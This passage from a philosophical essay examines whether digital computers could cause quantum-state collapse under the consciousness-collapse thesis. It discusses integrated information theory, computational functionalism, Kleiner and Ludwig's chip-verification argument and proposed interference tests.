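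Extra heat would be far harder to detect in a brain. The CUORE limit in the table corresponds to about 10⁻¹¹ watts per kilogram, while a human brain normally produces roughly 20 watts. Chalmers and McQueen contrast this kind of search with Feldmann and Tumulka's proposal to look for heat from collapse in the Kubacher Kristallhöhle, a German cave. The cave stays at 9 °C all year, so steady extra heat in the rock would be easier to notice.

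## Whether an ordinary digital computer could cause collapse

The consciousness-collapse thesis implies that a digital computer causes collapse if it is conscious or contains something conscious. Determining whether any computer meets this condition requires a separate theory of consciousness, and the main theories differ on which features of the machine matter.

According to integrated information theory (IIT), whether a machine is conscious depends on how the parts of its hardware affect one another. According to computational functionalism, it depends on the program, because performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Biological theories require living tissue. These differences don't always determine whether a digital machine could be conscious. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out, functionalists can deny that any digital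 machine is conscious if they hold that the right computations are analogue. Someone who rejects functionalism can still accept that digital machines with the right hardware architecture are conscious.

### A random bit in an empty room

Imagine a computer in a sealed, soundproof room with no people or animals in it.

1. A photon meets a half-silvered mirror that has a detector on each path beyond it.
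2. A few nanoseconds after a detector responds, a latch in the computer (a small circuit that holds one bit) stores 0 for path a or 1 for path b.
3. A millisecond later, a program reads the bit. It turns a lamp green for 0 or blue for 1, and writes the colour and the time in a log.
4. An hour later, a technician opens the door.

If nothing in the room causes collapse, the state just before she looks is

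(|a⟩|D_a⟩|0⟩|green⟩ + |b⟩|D_b⟩|1⟩|blue⟩)/√2

where D_a and D_b are the two states of the detectors, and "green" and "blue" cover the log as well as the lamp. The theories disagree about how long this superposition lasts.

| Theory of consciousness | What causes the collapse | When the bit becomes definite |
|---|---|---|
| IIT 3.0, as Chalmers and McQueen use it | latches in the chip | any time after storage, depending on the collapse rate |
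| IIT 4.0, or IIT with a high threshold for Φ | probably the technician | after an hour |
| Computational functionalism, if the program is conscious | the program | when the bit changes the program's experience |
| Computational functionalism, if it is not | the technician | after an hour |
| Biological theories | the technician | after an hour |
| Dualism | whatever its laws connect with experience | unknown |

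The technician finds a green lamp half the time on every row, so her observations can't tell the rows apart.

### Why the program doesn't count in IIT

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), including IIT's founder Giulio Tononi, applied IIT to pairs of functionally equivalent systems made of simple on–off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other.

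The revised version of *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay on free will, compares a system of four logic gates with a 117-gate computer that simulates it. IIT 4.0 uses φ_s to decide whether a set of units forms a single whole, and Φ to measure the total richness of that whole's structure. The four gates together have φ_s above zero, so they form one small conscious system with many distinctions and relations. The computer as a whole has φ_s = 0. Some of its parts, such as the memory registers and the clock, have φ_s above zero, but their structures are trivial and would be the same whichever system the computer simulated.

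A large machine can have a φ_s of zero. A computer's clock sends pulses to the other gates and receives nothing back from them, so cutting all connections from the other gates to the clock loses nothing. Because φ_s measures the loss under the least damaging cut, any set of units that includes such a clock scores zero. Loading a new program changes the contents of memory but adds no connection back to the clock, so the score stays at zero.

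Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could reproduce our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience. This conclusion extends well beyond 117 gates. The free-will essay states that the result does not depend on the size of either system, but it sets aside quantum computers and fully neuromorphic ones, whose circuits physically imitate networks of neurons. The neuromorphic exception matters because IIT does not rule out consciousness in silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain with nearly the same causal structure as a natural one would be conscious as we are, whereas a conventional computer would probably break up into many parts, whatever software it ran.

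The same reasoning applies to current AI. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, say that under IIT, feed-forward networks, in which signals never return to an earlier unit, are not conscious. But a language model's artificial neurons are numbers in memory, and IIT applies to the transistors that store and change those numbers, so it doesn't matter whether the neurons form such a network. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which disputes IIT's conclusion, Tononi and Koch expect a digital computer to have very low Φ because the next state of each transistor depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine.

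IIT's supporters have since put the point more cautiously. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, are confident that no AI system is conscious because of what it does. They say that whether one could be conscious because of its causal structure "remains to be studied". Under IIT, several small units can count as one larger unit if this raises φ_s, which complicates the question. The larger units must have integrated causal power of their own, so we can't group a chip's transistors arbitrarily to make them resemble a brain. But nobody has done the calculation for a commercial processor.

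### Could latches collapse states by themselves?

If a computer's registers and clock are tiny conscious systems, the computer could cause collapse even if neither the machine as a whole nor its program has any experience. So showing that a computer causes collapse would not show that the AI running on it is conscious.

Take the latch that stores the random bit. A common design uses two inverters, A and B, each of which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 and feeds its output to the other. The latch has two stable states, 10 and 01. It is the feedback dyad with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged on one unit. If the inverters are the right units, we can find its Q-shapes in the same way as before, again listing the probabilities of 00, 01, 10 and 11:

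| State of the latch | Point for A | Point for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (½, 0, ½, 0) | (0, 0, ½, ½) |
| 01 | (0, ½, 0, ½) | (½, ½, 0, 0) |

All eight entries differ by ½. Each appears twice, once for the previous moment and once for the next, so 16 collapse operators assign different numbers to the two states. Each unit has a weight of ½, so each operator's numbers differ by ½, as they did for Schrödinger's dyad. The collapse rate is therefore

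Γ = (λ/2) × 16 × (½)² = 2λ

which is twice the rate for Schrödinger's dyad. What the bit means to the program makes no difference.

A strict ban on superposed Q-shapes would freeze the latch in its first value, just as it would keep a sleeper asleep. Computers overwrite their latches billions of times a second, which is another reason to reject such a ban. If superposed Q-shapes are unstable rather than banned, the result depends on λ.

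Suppose again that a superposition in the dyad lasts about a day, or 100,000 seconds, while a superposition of clearly different human experiences lasts a tenth of a second. Then λ is 10⁻⁵ per second, and a single latch stays in superposition for about 14 hours. But the program follows one set of instructions for green and another for blue, so other latches soon hold different values too. If each latch is a separate conscious system with its own collapse noise, their rates add up. With a million latches in different states, the total rate is 20 per second, and the superposition lasts about a twentieth of a second.

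In that case the computer would collapse the bit about as quickly as a person would. A program that made more latches differ would still cause collapse sooner. Continuous spontaneous localization relies on the same effect to collapse pointers quickly.

The optical experiment for the dyad would not detect such a small λ. We estimated that it could detect collapse only at rates of 200 per second or more, which is 20 million times higher than λ. So even if the photons showed full interference, ordinary computers could still cause collapse through sheer numbers.

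On this version of the theory, people would have no special role in most laboratories. The electronics of a modern particle detector contain their own feedback circuits, so they could collapse the photon's state before the computer stored anything. Many measuring devices would contain consciousness, whereas Wigner treated them as inanimate. Some people may welcome this result, because the lamp in the sealed room would have a definite colour long before anyone saw it. But it gives up the original picture, in which a friend does something that an instrument cannot.

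The whole result depends on the disputed reading of IIT 3.0 described earlier. McQueen and colleagues found that in IIT 4.0 all four states of the dyad count as one experience, so a superposition of a latch's two values would be stable. It would also be stable if the threshold for consciousness were above the latch's Φ. Since the computer as a whole has a Φ of zero, under IIT with such a threshold brains could cause collapse but conventional computers could not.

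### The unfolding argument

IIT's conclusion about computers depends on treating feedback in the hardware as essential. The unfolding argument, mentioned earlier as an objection to IIT's scientific standing, challenges this assumption on the grounds that feedback can be replaced with a longer chain of parts.

To imitate the feedback dyad for 1,000 steps, we build 1,001 pairs of units and connect each pair only to the next one. A's value in the first pair goes to B in the second, B's value goes to A, and the same wiring repeats for each later pair. Each pair shows what the dyad would have shown at one step, but no signal returns to an earlier unit. The same construction works for a larger network with inputs, provided that each input reaches the layer for the right moment. The result can be enormous, but over the chosen period it gives the same output as the original network for any input.

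Yet according to IIT, the unfolded chain as a whole has no integrated information. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) discusses an objection based on this: if changing a mechanism can remove consciousness without changing any outward response, the mechanism cannot be necessary to explain the data. So either the unfolded chain shows that IIT is false, or no report could count against the theory.

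Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2019 that the argument assumes functionalism or behaviourism. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) accepts that systems can behave identically but differ in experience. It describes three networks, each with three units, that produce the same outputs and pass through equivalent sequences of eight overall states but have different causal structures. In one, unit A sends signals to B and C but receives none back, so the network splits into two small conscious systems.

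Marshall and colleagues say evidence for the theory could come instead from testing it on healthy adults, who are certainly conscious, before extending it to harder cases such as brain-injured patients, animals and machines. This approach is reasonable, and other sciences also extend well-tested theories to things they cannot observe. But every human brain is full of feedback, so comparing people who are awake with people who are asleep can't show whether consciousness requires feedback itself or only the functions a brain uses feedback to perform. Such tests could therefore support IIT without proving its claim about unfolded networks.

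*If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2023) is mainly an argument about how manufacturers verify chips, but it also traces the problem to IIT's mathematics. IIT calculates an experience from a description of a system's physical behaviour, but the experience never changes that behaviour. Under a collapse law it would, by removing interference. On the IIT 3.0 model, a computer with latches could collapse the random bit in the sealed room, while one that used fresh circuits for every step would leave it in superposition.

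### Can a law of physics refer to a program?

Under computational functionalism, the program itself could cause collapse. If the program in the sealed room is conscious, the bit becomes definite when it affects the program's experience. The bit can stay in superposition if the program never opens the file that contains it, or if reading it doesn't affect the program's experience. The same program would cause collapse on any computer that ran it properly, but the collapse law would then have to refer to program states, which many different physical states can realise.

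We can write a collapse law based on program states for one particular computer. Suppose voltages above a certain level count as 1 and voltages below it count as 0. A collapse operator can assign one number to every physical state in which the program's variable is 1 and another number to every state in which it is 0. This operator is no stranger than one for a pointer's position, which also groups together countless arrangements of atoms. It is harder to find a general rule that maps the physical states of any object to program states.

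If the rule for what counts as running a program is too loose, everything is a computer. Suppose a program shows green, then blue, then green again, and a rock passes through three slightly different physical states, r₁, r₂ and r₃. If we label r₁ and r₃ "green" and r₂ "blue", the rock counts as running the program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of relabelling to argue that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. If running a program in this loose sense were enough for collapse, a law about conscious programs would apply to rocks.

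Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, rule out the rock with two conditions. The match between physical states and program states must hold for every relevant input and disturbance, not just for a single run. The groups of physical states must also make a real difference to how the object behaves, rather than merely reflect how an observer labels them. Kanai and Ma don't discuss collapse, but a collapse law needs this kind of restriction because it could not depend on how someone chose to label a rock.

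They also describe an exact way to identify a machine's functional states, from their earlier work. Two internal states x and y count as the same functional state if the machine would give the same output from either of them after every possible sequence of inputs w:

o(δ*(x, w)) = o(δ*(y, w)) for every w

Here δ*(x, w) is the state the machine reaches from x after the inputs w, and o gives the output for that state.

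Suppose a counter has internal states 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each pulse moves it up by one, and after 3 it returns to 0. Its only output shows whether the count is odd or even. States 0 and 2 always give the same outputs after the same pulses, so they are one functional state, and 1 and 3 are another. A law based on functional states would collapse a superposition of 0 and 1 but not one of 0 and 2.

This is precise only once we have decided what counts as an output. Suppose another wire already in the counter carries a signal when the count is 2 or more. If we call that wire an output, all four states are functionally different, and the superposition of 0 and 2 should collapse. If we call it an internal wire, the superposition should last. The counter is physically the same under both descriptions, so a law of nature would have to specify where a system ends and its outputs begin.

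The definition also treats a thinking machine and a gigantic lookup table as equivalent if they would always give the same answers. Kanai and Ma think that a theory of consciousness needs to distinguish them, so they extend the definition to cover what would happen inside the machine if someone disturbed its parts. For instance, disrupting a workspace that shares information between modules would cut some of them off from it, and the extended definition would include which ones. A lookup table has no such workspace. But Kanai and Ma leave the choice of which disturbances and internal measurements matter to a theory of consciousness, and a collapse law would need to specify them too.

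Idle machinery poses a further difficulty for a law that ties collapse to the program a machine runs. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined a simple machine, Olympia, that goes through a fixed sequence of movements. Backup mechanisms would take over if the input changed, but in this case it doesn't. With the backups attached, the machine runs the program because it would respond correctly to other inputs. If we jam the backups, it no longer runs the program, although every moving part moves exactly as before. Under such a law, jamming an idle backup could change how fast a superposition collapses in the working parts. IIT has a similar problem because a Q-shape also depends on what would happen in other circumstances.

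Even with a satisfactory rule, a collapse onto program states might make less definite than we expect. Suppose a program stores a variable in two bits, which are equal when the variable is 0 and different when it is 1. In the state

(|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2

the variable is definitely 1, yet neither bit has a definite value. A law that makes only the variable definite would leave this superposition in the memory. This is the functionalist counterpart of Chalmers and McQueen's admission that a definite Q-shape might not give objects definite positions.

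A collapse law could in principle be defined over program states, but nobody has yet written one that covers machines in general. IIT also needs a rule for dividing physical objects into units, but given those units, it specifies how to calculate the rest. Functionalists have not agreed on which computations are conscious, let alone on how much two program states must differ for a collapse law to treat them as different experiences.

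Kanai and Ma argue that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must identify a relevant structure that it lacks, though they don't claim that present digital systems are conscious. Findlay and colleagues identify one, the causal structure that IIT measures, so the disagreement is about whether consciousness depends on that structure. The collapse thesis is compatible with either answer, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

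### Living tissue and dualist laws

Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. On a theory of this kind, no conventional chip causes collapse, whatever its wiring or program. The lamp in the sealed room has no definite colour until the technician sees it. If the program instead sends an order to a stock exchange, the exchange's computers join the superposition, and the price becomes definite when it makes a difference to some person's or animal's experience. A physical effect on a conscious being's body would not be enough. A green lamp might warm the wall slightly differently from a blue one, and the technician's skin might respond to the difference, but the superposition remains if her experience is the same in both cases.

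A biological collapse law has a clear implication for chips, but it still needs an exact trigger. Candidates include metabolism, the electrical activity of cell membranes and the regulation of a whole body. Depending on the trigger, human neurons that grow in a dish and receive the random bit through electrodes might or might not cause collapse. Albert's complaint about imprecision applies here as well, because "living" is no more exact than "conscious". The law would also be difficult to test. Many methods of isolating a system from its surroundings use low temperatures, and Chalmers and McQueen note that the biology may break down at those temperatures.

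The laws that property dualists propose could refer to causal structure, computation or living cells, and dualism by itself gives no reason to expect one rather than another. Chalmers and McQueen allow a single experience to correspond to a list of different physical states. That list could include both a brain state and a chip state, or it could include no chip states. A dualist therefore needs a criterion from one of the other theories to reach a conclusion about computers.

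### Why a warm computer can't take an interference test

In principle, an interference experiment on the computer in the sealed room would show whether the computer had collapsed the bit. As in the test on von Neumann's particle and pointer, the result would be "plus" every time if nothing had collapsed, but only half the time if the computer had collapsed the bit.

Heat makes this interference experiment impossible in practice. Storing a bit in a conventional chip and driving the wires attached to it uses something like 10⁻¹⁵ joules, about 250,000 times the typical energy of a single thermal vibration at room temperature. If just 1,000 vibrations in the chip end up in slightly different states for 0 and 1, with an overlap of 0.99 each, their combined overlap is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. An experiment that left out these vibrations would then give "plus" 50.002% of the time even without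 collapse. To recover the interference, we would have to include every such vibration in the measurement, along with the light from the lamp and the air it warmed.

We also could not detect collapse as a small extra loss of interference on top of decoherence. If decoherence takes a femtosecond and the computer causes collapse at a rate of 20 per second, collapse reduces the remaining contrast during that femtosecond by about two parts in 100 trillion. The much larger uncertainty about the rate of decoherence would hide this effect.

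Cooling an ordinary chip would not be enough to show interference between two of its calculations, because its design depends on losing information. An AND gate gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so the input can't be recovered from a 0. The Schrödinger equation never merges different states into one, so the missing information must pass into the surroundings, mostly as heat. A latch also discards information when it corrects a slightly wrong voltage to a clean 0 or 1. These features make digital computers reliable, but they also spread a record of the data into the surroundings. A computer that could show interference would have to work without leaving such a record, which is what engineers try to achieve in a quantum computer.

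## What collapse would change in a computer's behaviour

An ordinary computer is too warm for an interference test, so we might look for signs of collapse in its behaviour instead. This would reveal nothing if its consciousness caused collapse according to the Born rule, because collapse would then settle which outcome occurs without making any outcome likelier. Kleiner and Ludwig argued in 2023 that if consciousness affects how a system changes over time, no AI on today's processors can be conscious. Their argument works against theories in which consciousness alters a computer's calculations, but not against Born-rule collapse.

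### Selecting an outcome

Chalmers and McQueen describe how collapse could affect what people do as well as what they see. Suppose someone is in a superposition of seeing red and seeing blue. If her experience collapses to red, the matching brain state also becomes definite, and she will tend to say "I am experiencing red". Similarly, a superposition of choosing to raise the left hand and choosing to raise the right can collapse to one of those choices, and she then raises that hand.

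The Born rule fixes how often each hand goes up, whatever causes the collapse. If the amplitude for the left hand is 0.6, that hand goes up in 36% of cases. Chalmers and McQueen consider the objection that consciousness has at best a "dice-rolling role", and they accept most of it. On their model, consciousness does not make people more likely to act intelligently, or even to say that they are conscious.

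The same is true of a computer. Suppose the program in the sealed room always prints "I am conscious" after it turns the lamp green or blue. Both terms of the superposition contain that sentence, so it appears whichever term collapse removes. It would also appear if nothing collapsed, like the answers of Wigner's friend.

Chalmers and McQueen also concede that a classical computer could reproduce the behaviour of a conscious, collapsing brain by using pseudorandom numbers, which come from a fixed formula but pass ordinary statistical tests for randomness. To imitate the choice of hand, the program takes a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 and raises the left hand if the number is below 0.36. Chalmers and McQueen say one might have liked consciousness to have a role that nothing else could duplicate, but they do not see why such a role is essential.

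If this program were itself conscious, its consciousness would hardly ever have an occasion to cause collapse, because the formula gives one definite number each time and the program never enters a superposition of choosing left and choosing right. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* suggests that a direct link between consciousness and quantum physics would mean there is more to consciousness than classical digital computation. The consciousness-collapse thesis alone does not imply this. It concerns what consciousness does, so a classical program could still be conscious if the thesis were true.

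### Quantum zombies

If an experience is a physical property, such as a Q-shape, it has physical effects like any other physical property. A property dualist needs two further assumptions to explain how experience affects the brain. One is that a person is in a superposition of experiences exactly when her brain is in a superposition of the matching physical states. The other is that a fundamental law makes superpositions of experience unstable. Under these assumptions, when her experience becomes definite, so does her brain state.

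Critics can object that the brain state could trigger collapse without consciousness. They can describe a world with the same physical states and collapse equation as ours, in which the physical correlate of consciousness triggers collapse but nobody experiences anything. Its inhabitants, quantum zombies, would say and do what we do with the same probabilities, so consciousness looks redundant in our world too.

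Chalmers and McQueen reply that consciousness causes collapse in our world even if something else does so in the zombies' world. The zombie story gives the mathematical structure of an explanation but leaves out the actual cause. This is a fair point, because showing that something else could have produced an effect doesn't show that the actual cause did nothing.

The claim that consciousness itself, rather than its physical correlate, causes collapse is harder to justify. Chalmers and McQueen admit that no experiment could distinguish the two, since consciousness and its correlate always occur together. They see two advantages in their version. The basic law of collapse would refer to a basic property, and consciousness would have the causal role we ordinarily think it has. The first advantage matters only to someone who already regards consciousness as fundamental. The second is a reason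 to hope that the view is true, but it isn't evidence. So even if engineers proved that a chip collapses quantum states, a dualist could still wonder whether the chip had experiences or only the physical states that usually accompany them.

### The argument from chip verification

Kleiner and Ludwig base their argument on how manufacturers check processors. Every processor has a specification that fixes what it should do with each instruction. Before production, engineers use simulations and formal proofs to check that the design meets the specification (functional verification). After production, they test the actual chips (post-silicon verification). In *The case for neurons* (2024), the journal version of the argument, Kleiner and Ludwig mention one quantum effect that engineers must control, the tunnelling of electrons through the thin insulating layer inside a transistor.

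The argument has three premises:

1. Verification ensures that any effect that would change a processor's computation is absent or suppressed.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, some effect changes the system's computation.
3. AI systems run on processors.

Kleiner and Ludwig argue that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, meaning that a system evolves differently with it than without it, then AI systems are not conscious. In their example of dynamical relevance, a heavy box in a car's boot changes how the car moves, but the colour of the seats does not.

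The argument doesn't depend on what the program does. It applies equally to a perfect imitation of a brain's architecture and a pocket calculator, because both run on verified hardware. According to Kleiner and Ludwig, the obstacle to consciousness is that engineers force the chip to follow a formal description in which consciousness plays no part. The argument doesn't imply that deterministic systems cannot be conscious, and it doesn't apply to brains, because nobody forces a brain to follow such a description.

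### Reasons to assume dynamical relevance

Several familiar positions imply that consciousness is dynamically relevant, meaning that it changes how physical systems evolve. One is that consciousness has physical effects that physical causes alone can't explain. Another is that people act as they do only because they have feelings and care about them. Kleiner and Ludwig add that consciousness can give an organism an evolutionary advantage only if it affects what the organism does.

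Kleiner and Ludwig's main reason for assuming dynamical relevance comes from the science of consciousness. In a typical experiment, researchers show a volunteer an image followed by a pattern that masks it, and she presses a button if she consciously saw the image. They then compare her brain activity in the trials where she did and did not see it. Kleiner and Ludwig argue that researchers can learn about consciousness from this experiment only if the button presses or the brain recordings depend on her experience. In 2023 they called this a "very good, if not compelling" reason to assume dynamical relevance. In 2024 they wrote only that dynamical relevance may well be necessary for such research, and stressed that they had not established it.

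The more cautious wording is better because one thing can be a sign of another without being its effect. Thunder is a sign of a lightning flash, but the flash doesn't cause the thunder. An electrical discharge causes both. In the same way, a brain process could cause both the experience and the button press. The comparison isn't perfect, since we can observe lightning and thunder separately, whereas researchers can check a volunteer's experience only through her behaviour and her brain.

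Born-rule collapse does not meet this demand either. It changes the quantum state of the volunteer's brain, but she is equally likely to press the button whether or not her consciousness causes collapse. Anyone convinced by the argument from experiments therefore needs consciousness to do more than Born-rule collapse allows.

### The theorem and its proof

Kleiner and Ludwig turn the argument into a theorem about how theories describe change. For a theory T, they write k_T for the series of states that a system goes through from a given starting state, according to T. A theory of consciousness M describes physical states and experiences together, and k_M|T is the physical part of its description, expressed in the terms of T. Their definitions are as follows:

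- **Definition 1.** Consciousness is dynamically relevant according to M, relative to T, if the following holds for every system S and every starting state: S is conscious in k_M ⇒ k_M|T ≠ k_T.
- **Definition 2.** Consciousness is dynamically relevant without qualification only if it is so according to the true theory of consciousness, relative to at least one scientific theory T.
- **Definition 3.** An AI system is conscious according to M only if it is conscious in at least one of its computational evolutions.

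The theorem states: "If consciousness is dynamically relevant, then AI systems are not conscious."

In the simplest case, consciousness is dynamically relevant relative to the chip's specification, so a conscious chip would have to depart from that specification. A verified chip never does, so it validly follows that the chip is never conscious.

The effects of consciousness might instead occur below the level of the computation, for example in the chip's quantum state. Kleiner and Ludwig cover this case by introducing a fundamental theory, T_F, whose states determine the states that all the other theories describe. For practical purposes, T_F is quantum theory. They first prove that if consciousness is dynamically relevant relative to any scientific theory, it is also dynamically relevant relative to T_F. The proof then goes as follows:

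1. Suppose a verified AI system is conscious. By Definition 1, its actual evolution differs from the one that T_F predicts.
2. Because of verification, the actual evolution and the predicted one both carry out the same computation.
3. Whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation. So it must also be conscious in the evolution that T_F predicts.
4. By Definition 1, no conscious system evolves as T_F predicts. This is a contradiction, so the system is not conscious.

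Kleiner and Ludwig point out the "slightly funny" consequence that if an AI system says it is conscious, it cannot be saying so because it is conscious. If consciousness were the cause, it would be dynamically relevant, and by the theorem the system would not be conscious.

### Does Born-rule collapse change the computation?

If the consciousness-collapse thesis is true, the second premise of the informal argument is false. If a bit is definitely 0, there is nothing to collapse, and the chip continues as it would have anyway. If the bit is in a superposition of 0 and 1, the chip's state contains two terms, one in which it stores 0 and carries out the instructions for 0, and another in which it stores 1 and carries out the instructions for 1. The chip meets its specification in both terms, so it still does after collapse removes one of them.

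An engineer who fed a million random bits to the chip would find about half a million zeros and a correct response to every bit, wherever the collapse happened.

Collapse would not change how often a chip makes errors. Suppose an electron tunnels with a small amplitude, putting the chip into a superposition in which the wrong result has a squared amplitude of one in a million. Collapse then produces the wrong result in one in a million such cases, on average. Engineers who use the Born rule expect this error rate and design the chip to cope with it.

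### Does the theorem cover Born-rule collapse?

The formal proof does not use the second premise. It relies on Definition 1 and on the claim in step 3, so we need to check these separately.

Definition 1 is too strict for a collapse theory. It counts consciousness as dynamically relevant only if every conscious system, from every starting state, evolves differently from what T_F predicts. According to IIT 3.0, the feedback dyad in state 00 is conscious, and it stays in 00 forever. It never enters a superposition of experiences, so the collapse terms in Chalmers and McQueen's equation are always zero and the dyad obeys the Schrödinger equation. Under Definition 1, this one example makes consciousness dynamically irrelevant in their model, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

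We could relax Definition 1 to require only that consciousness sometimes makes a difference. Collapse would then count as dynamically relevant, but the proof would fail at step 4, because some conscious systems would evolve exactly as T_F predicts.

A defender of the theorem could instead apply the proof only to cases where collapse does occur, such as a conscious program that receives a superposed bit. The proof then depends entirely on step 3, which Kleiner and Ludwig present as a consequence of Definition 3. But step 3 does not follow from that definition, and similar reasoning leads to an absurd result.

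We can call a chip busy if it carries out more than a billion operations per second. A theory that ignores the heat from the chip's own operations predicts a constant temperature. A busy chip always warms up, so its actual evolution always differs from the predicted one. Suppose that the warming never causes an error, so both evolutions carry out the same computation. Whether a chip is busy depends only on its computation, so by the reasoning in step 3, the chip must also be busy in the predicted evolution, in which it stays cool. But busy chips always warm up, so we would have to conclude that no such chip is ever busy.

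The mistake is to assume that the chip could really go through the predicted evolution. A chip that carried out the same computation while staying cool would count as busy, but the laws of nature do not allow such a chip. Similarly, a functionalist can hold that a program's consciousness depends only on its computation and that a conscious program can't remain indefinitely in a large superposition of experiences. On this view, the evolution without collapse is impossible, so the fact that the program would have to be conscious during it is no objection.

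If this criticism is right, the theorem holds only where consciousness changes the computation itself, so it fails for Born-rule collapse, which leaves the computation unchanged.

Kleiner and Ludwig discuss a similar case, that of chips with a probabilistic specification. They accept that consciousness could influence which outcome occurs on such a chip, provided that it did not change the probabilities, but they doubt that this is enough freedom for the systematic effects they expect consciousness to have. Chalmers and McQueen's model needs exactly this freedom, and Kleiner and Ludwig's doubt does not show that consciousness cannot play such a limited role. They also allow that verification of a quantum computer might leave room for consciousness if consciousness causes collapse. An ordinary computer with a photon detector attached leaves the same kind of room, since its specification does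 not determine which bit the detector will send.

### Replies from functionalists

Dynamical relevance is a stronger assumption than the car example suggests. Kleiner and Ludwig proved that if consciousness is dynamically relevant relative to any scientific theory, it is dynamically relevant relative to quantum theory. So if consciousness is dynamically relevant, every conscious system departs from quantum theory's predictions. Many materialists believe that consciousness is a brain process that guides most of what we do. But because they also believe that brains obey quantum theory, they must deny that consciousness is dynamically relevant in the formal sense.

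Kleiner and Ludwig give global workspace theory as an example of a theory that implies dynamical relevance. They reason that a brain with a workspace processes information differently from a brain without one. But the neurons in the workspace still obey ordinary physics. On a chip, the workspace would be part of the program, so a chip that met its specification would run the workspace rather than suppress it.

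The view Ma and Kanai (2026) defend in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* supports this reply. They hold, as in their paper on simulated consciousness, that what a system computes depends on how it would respond to changes, not on how an observer labels its states. If we change a stored bit in a working chip, the later steps change too, but if we change one frame in a recording of the chip's states, the rest of the recording plays on as before.

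Verification checks that the chip would respond correctly to different inputs. On a view like Ma and Kanai's, it therefore protects the organisation that a program's consciousness would depend on. But a biological naturalist could accept this account of computation and still deny that computation produces experience.

### Later versions of the argument

In the 2024 version, Kleiner and Ludwig compare their result to the no-go theorems of physics, which often draw attention to their assumptions more than they settle a question. They also answer the objection that their theorem would cause problems for biological theories of consciousness. They reply that the theorem applies only to verified hardware, and that a biological theory can accept or reject dynamical relevance. They suggest that brains perform "mortal computation", the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's term for computation that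 cannot be separated from the particular hardware that performs it. Kleiner developed this idea in another paper the same year.

Hoel (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about today's language models in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, but he infers from the unfolding argument that consciousness requires continual learning. A system that never stopped learning would meet this requirement even on a verified processor, but Kleiner and Ludwig's argument would still count against its being conscious.

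### Collapse biased toward intelligent choices

Chalmers and McQueen mention one way to give consciousness a bigger role. Perceptions might collapse according to the Born rule, which would explain the results of quantum experiments, while experiences of choosing might collapse more often to the intelligent option. They don't find the idea especially attractive, because it gives up the simplicity of quantum mechanics, but they think present evidence doesn't rule it out.

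The idea also conflicts with relativity. Suppose two distant computers share a pair of entangled particles in the state (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2, and a conscious program on the first computer uses its particle to choose between two options. If option 1 is wiser, a bias might make the particle come out as 1 in 60% of cases, and the second computer would then find 1 equally often. If someone changed the task so that option 0 became wiser, the figure would drop to 40%. By repeating this with many pairs, people at the first computer could send messages faster than light. Under the Born rule, the second computer finds 1 half the time whatever the first computer does.

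The bias would have very little effect on most of a computer's work. Suppose a program is about to make a foolish choice but would make a wise one if a single stored bit flipped. If the squared amplitude for a flip is one in a million, and the bias makes the wise choice 10,000 times as likely as the Born rule would, the program will choose wisely in only about one case in a hundred.

If the computer uses simple error correction, storing three copies of the bit and going with the majority, at least two copies must flip to change the result. The Born-rule probability of this is about three in a trillion if the copies are independent. With the same bias as before, the program makes the better choice only about three times in 100 million. Kleiner and Ludwig's informal argument works as intended in this case, because engineers have built the chip to suppress departures from its program, including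 helpful ones.

Post-silicon tests could miss such an effect, since they cover only a sample of cases. There are 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, and a chip that added a billion pairs per second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Kleiner and Ludwig answer that the faults these tests miss are probably random, while the effects of consciousness should be systematic. But the effects might occur only while a conscious program is running, and factory tests might never run one. The effects would then appear after testing, as errors that recurred in certain programs and improved those programs' choices.

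Error correction cannot protect a program that bases its choice on a random bit from a photon detector, because the bit has no correct value to restore. The two outcomes also start out equally likely, so even a small bias would have a noticeable effect.

This makes biased collapse much easier to test than Born-rule collapse. Experimenters could have a program use random bits to choose between two options 10,000 times, and vary which option is wiser without changing the photon source or the detector. The Born rule predicts 5,000 wise choices, give or take 50. If collapse favoured the wiser option 60% of the time, the program would make about 6,000 wise choices, which chance could not plausibly explain. A result near 5,000 would count against biased collapse only if the program was conscious and experienced the random bit as its own choice.

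## Testing a mind that runs on a quantum computer

Born-rule collapse leaves a computer's behaviour unchanged, but an interference test could still reveal the collapse. The ideal subject would be a person, because we already know that people are conscious. That test is far beyond anyone's abilities, so the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 to use an artificial observer whose observations experimenters could undo. It would run on what we now call a quantum computer.

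### Interference on a person

Chalmers and McQueen imagine isolating a person from her surroundings, putting her into a superposition of two experiences and checking for interference between them. If interference appeared, she had not collapsed the superposition, which would count heavily against the consciousness-collapse thesis. If it failed to appear, and decoherence could not explain why, we would have evidence that humans cause collapse, although the cause might be some feature of humans other than consciousness. (Their text attaches both conclusions to interference that is "not observed", which is a slip.)

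The obvious obstacle is isolating a person. At rest she gives off about 100 watts of heat, enough for about 10²² infrared photons a second, and those photons carry away information about what her body is doing. A sealed capsule would keep the photons in, but the experimenters would then have to control everything inside it.

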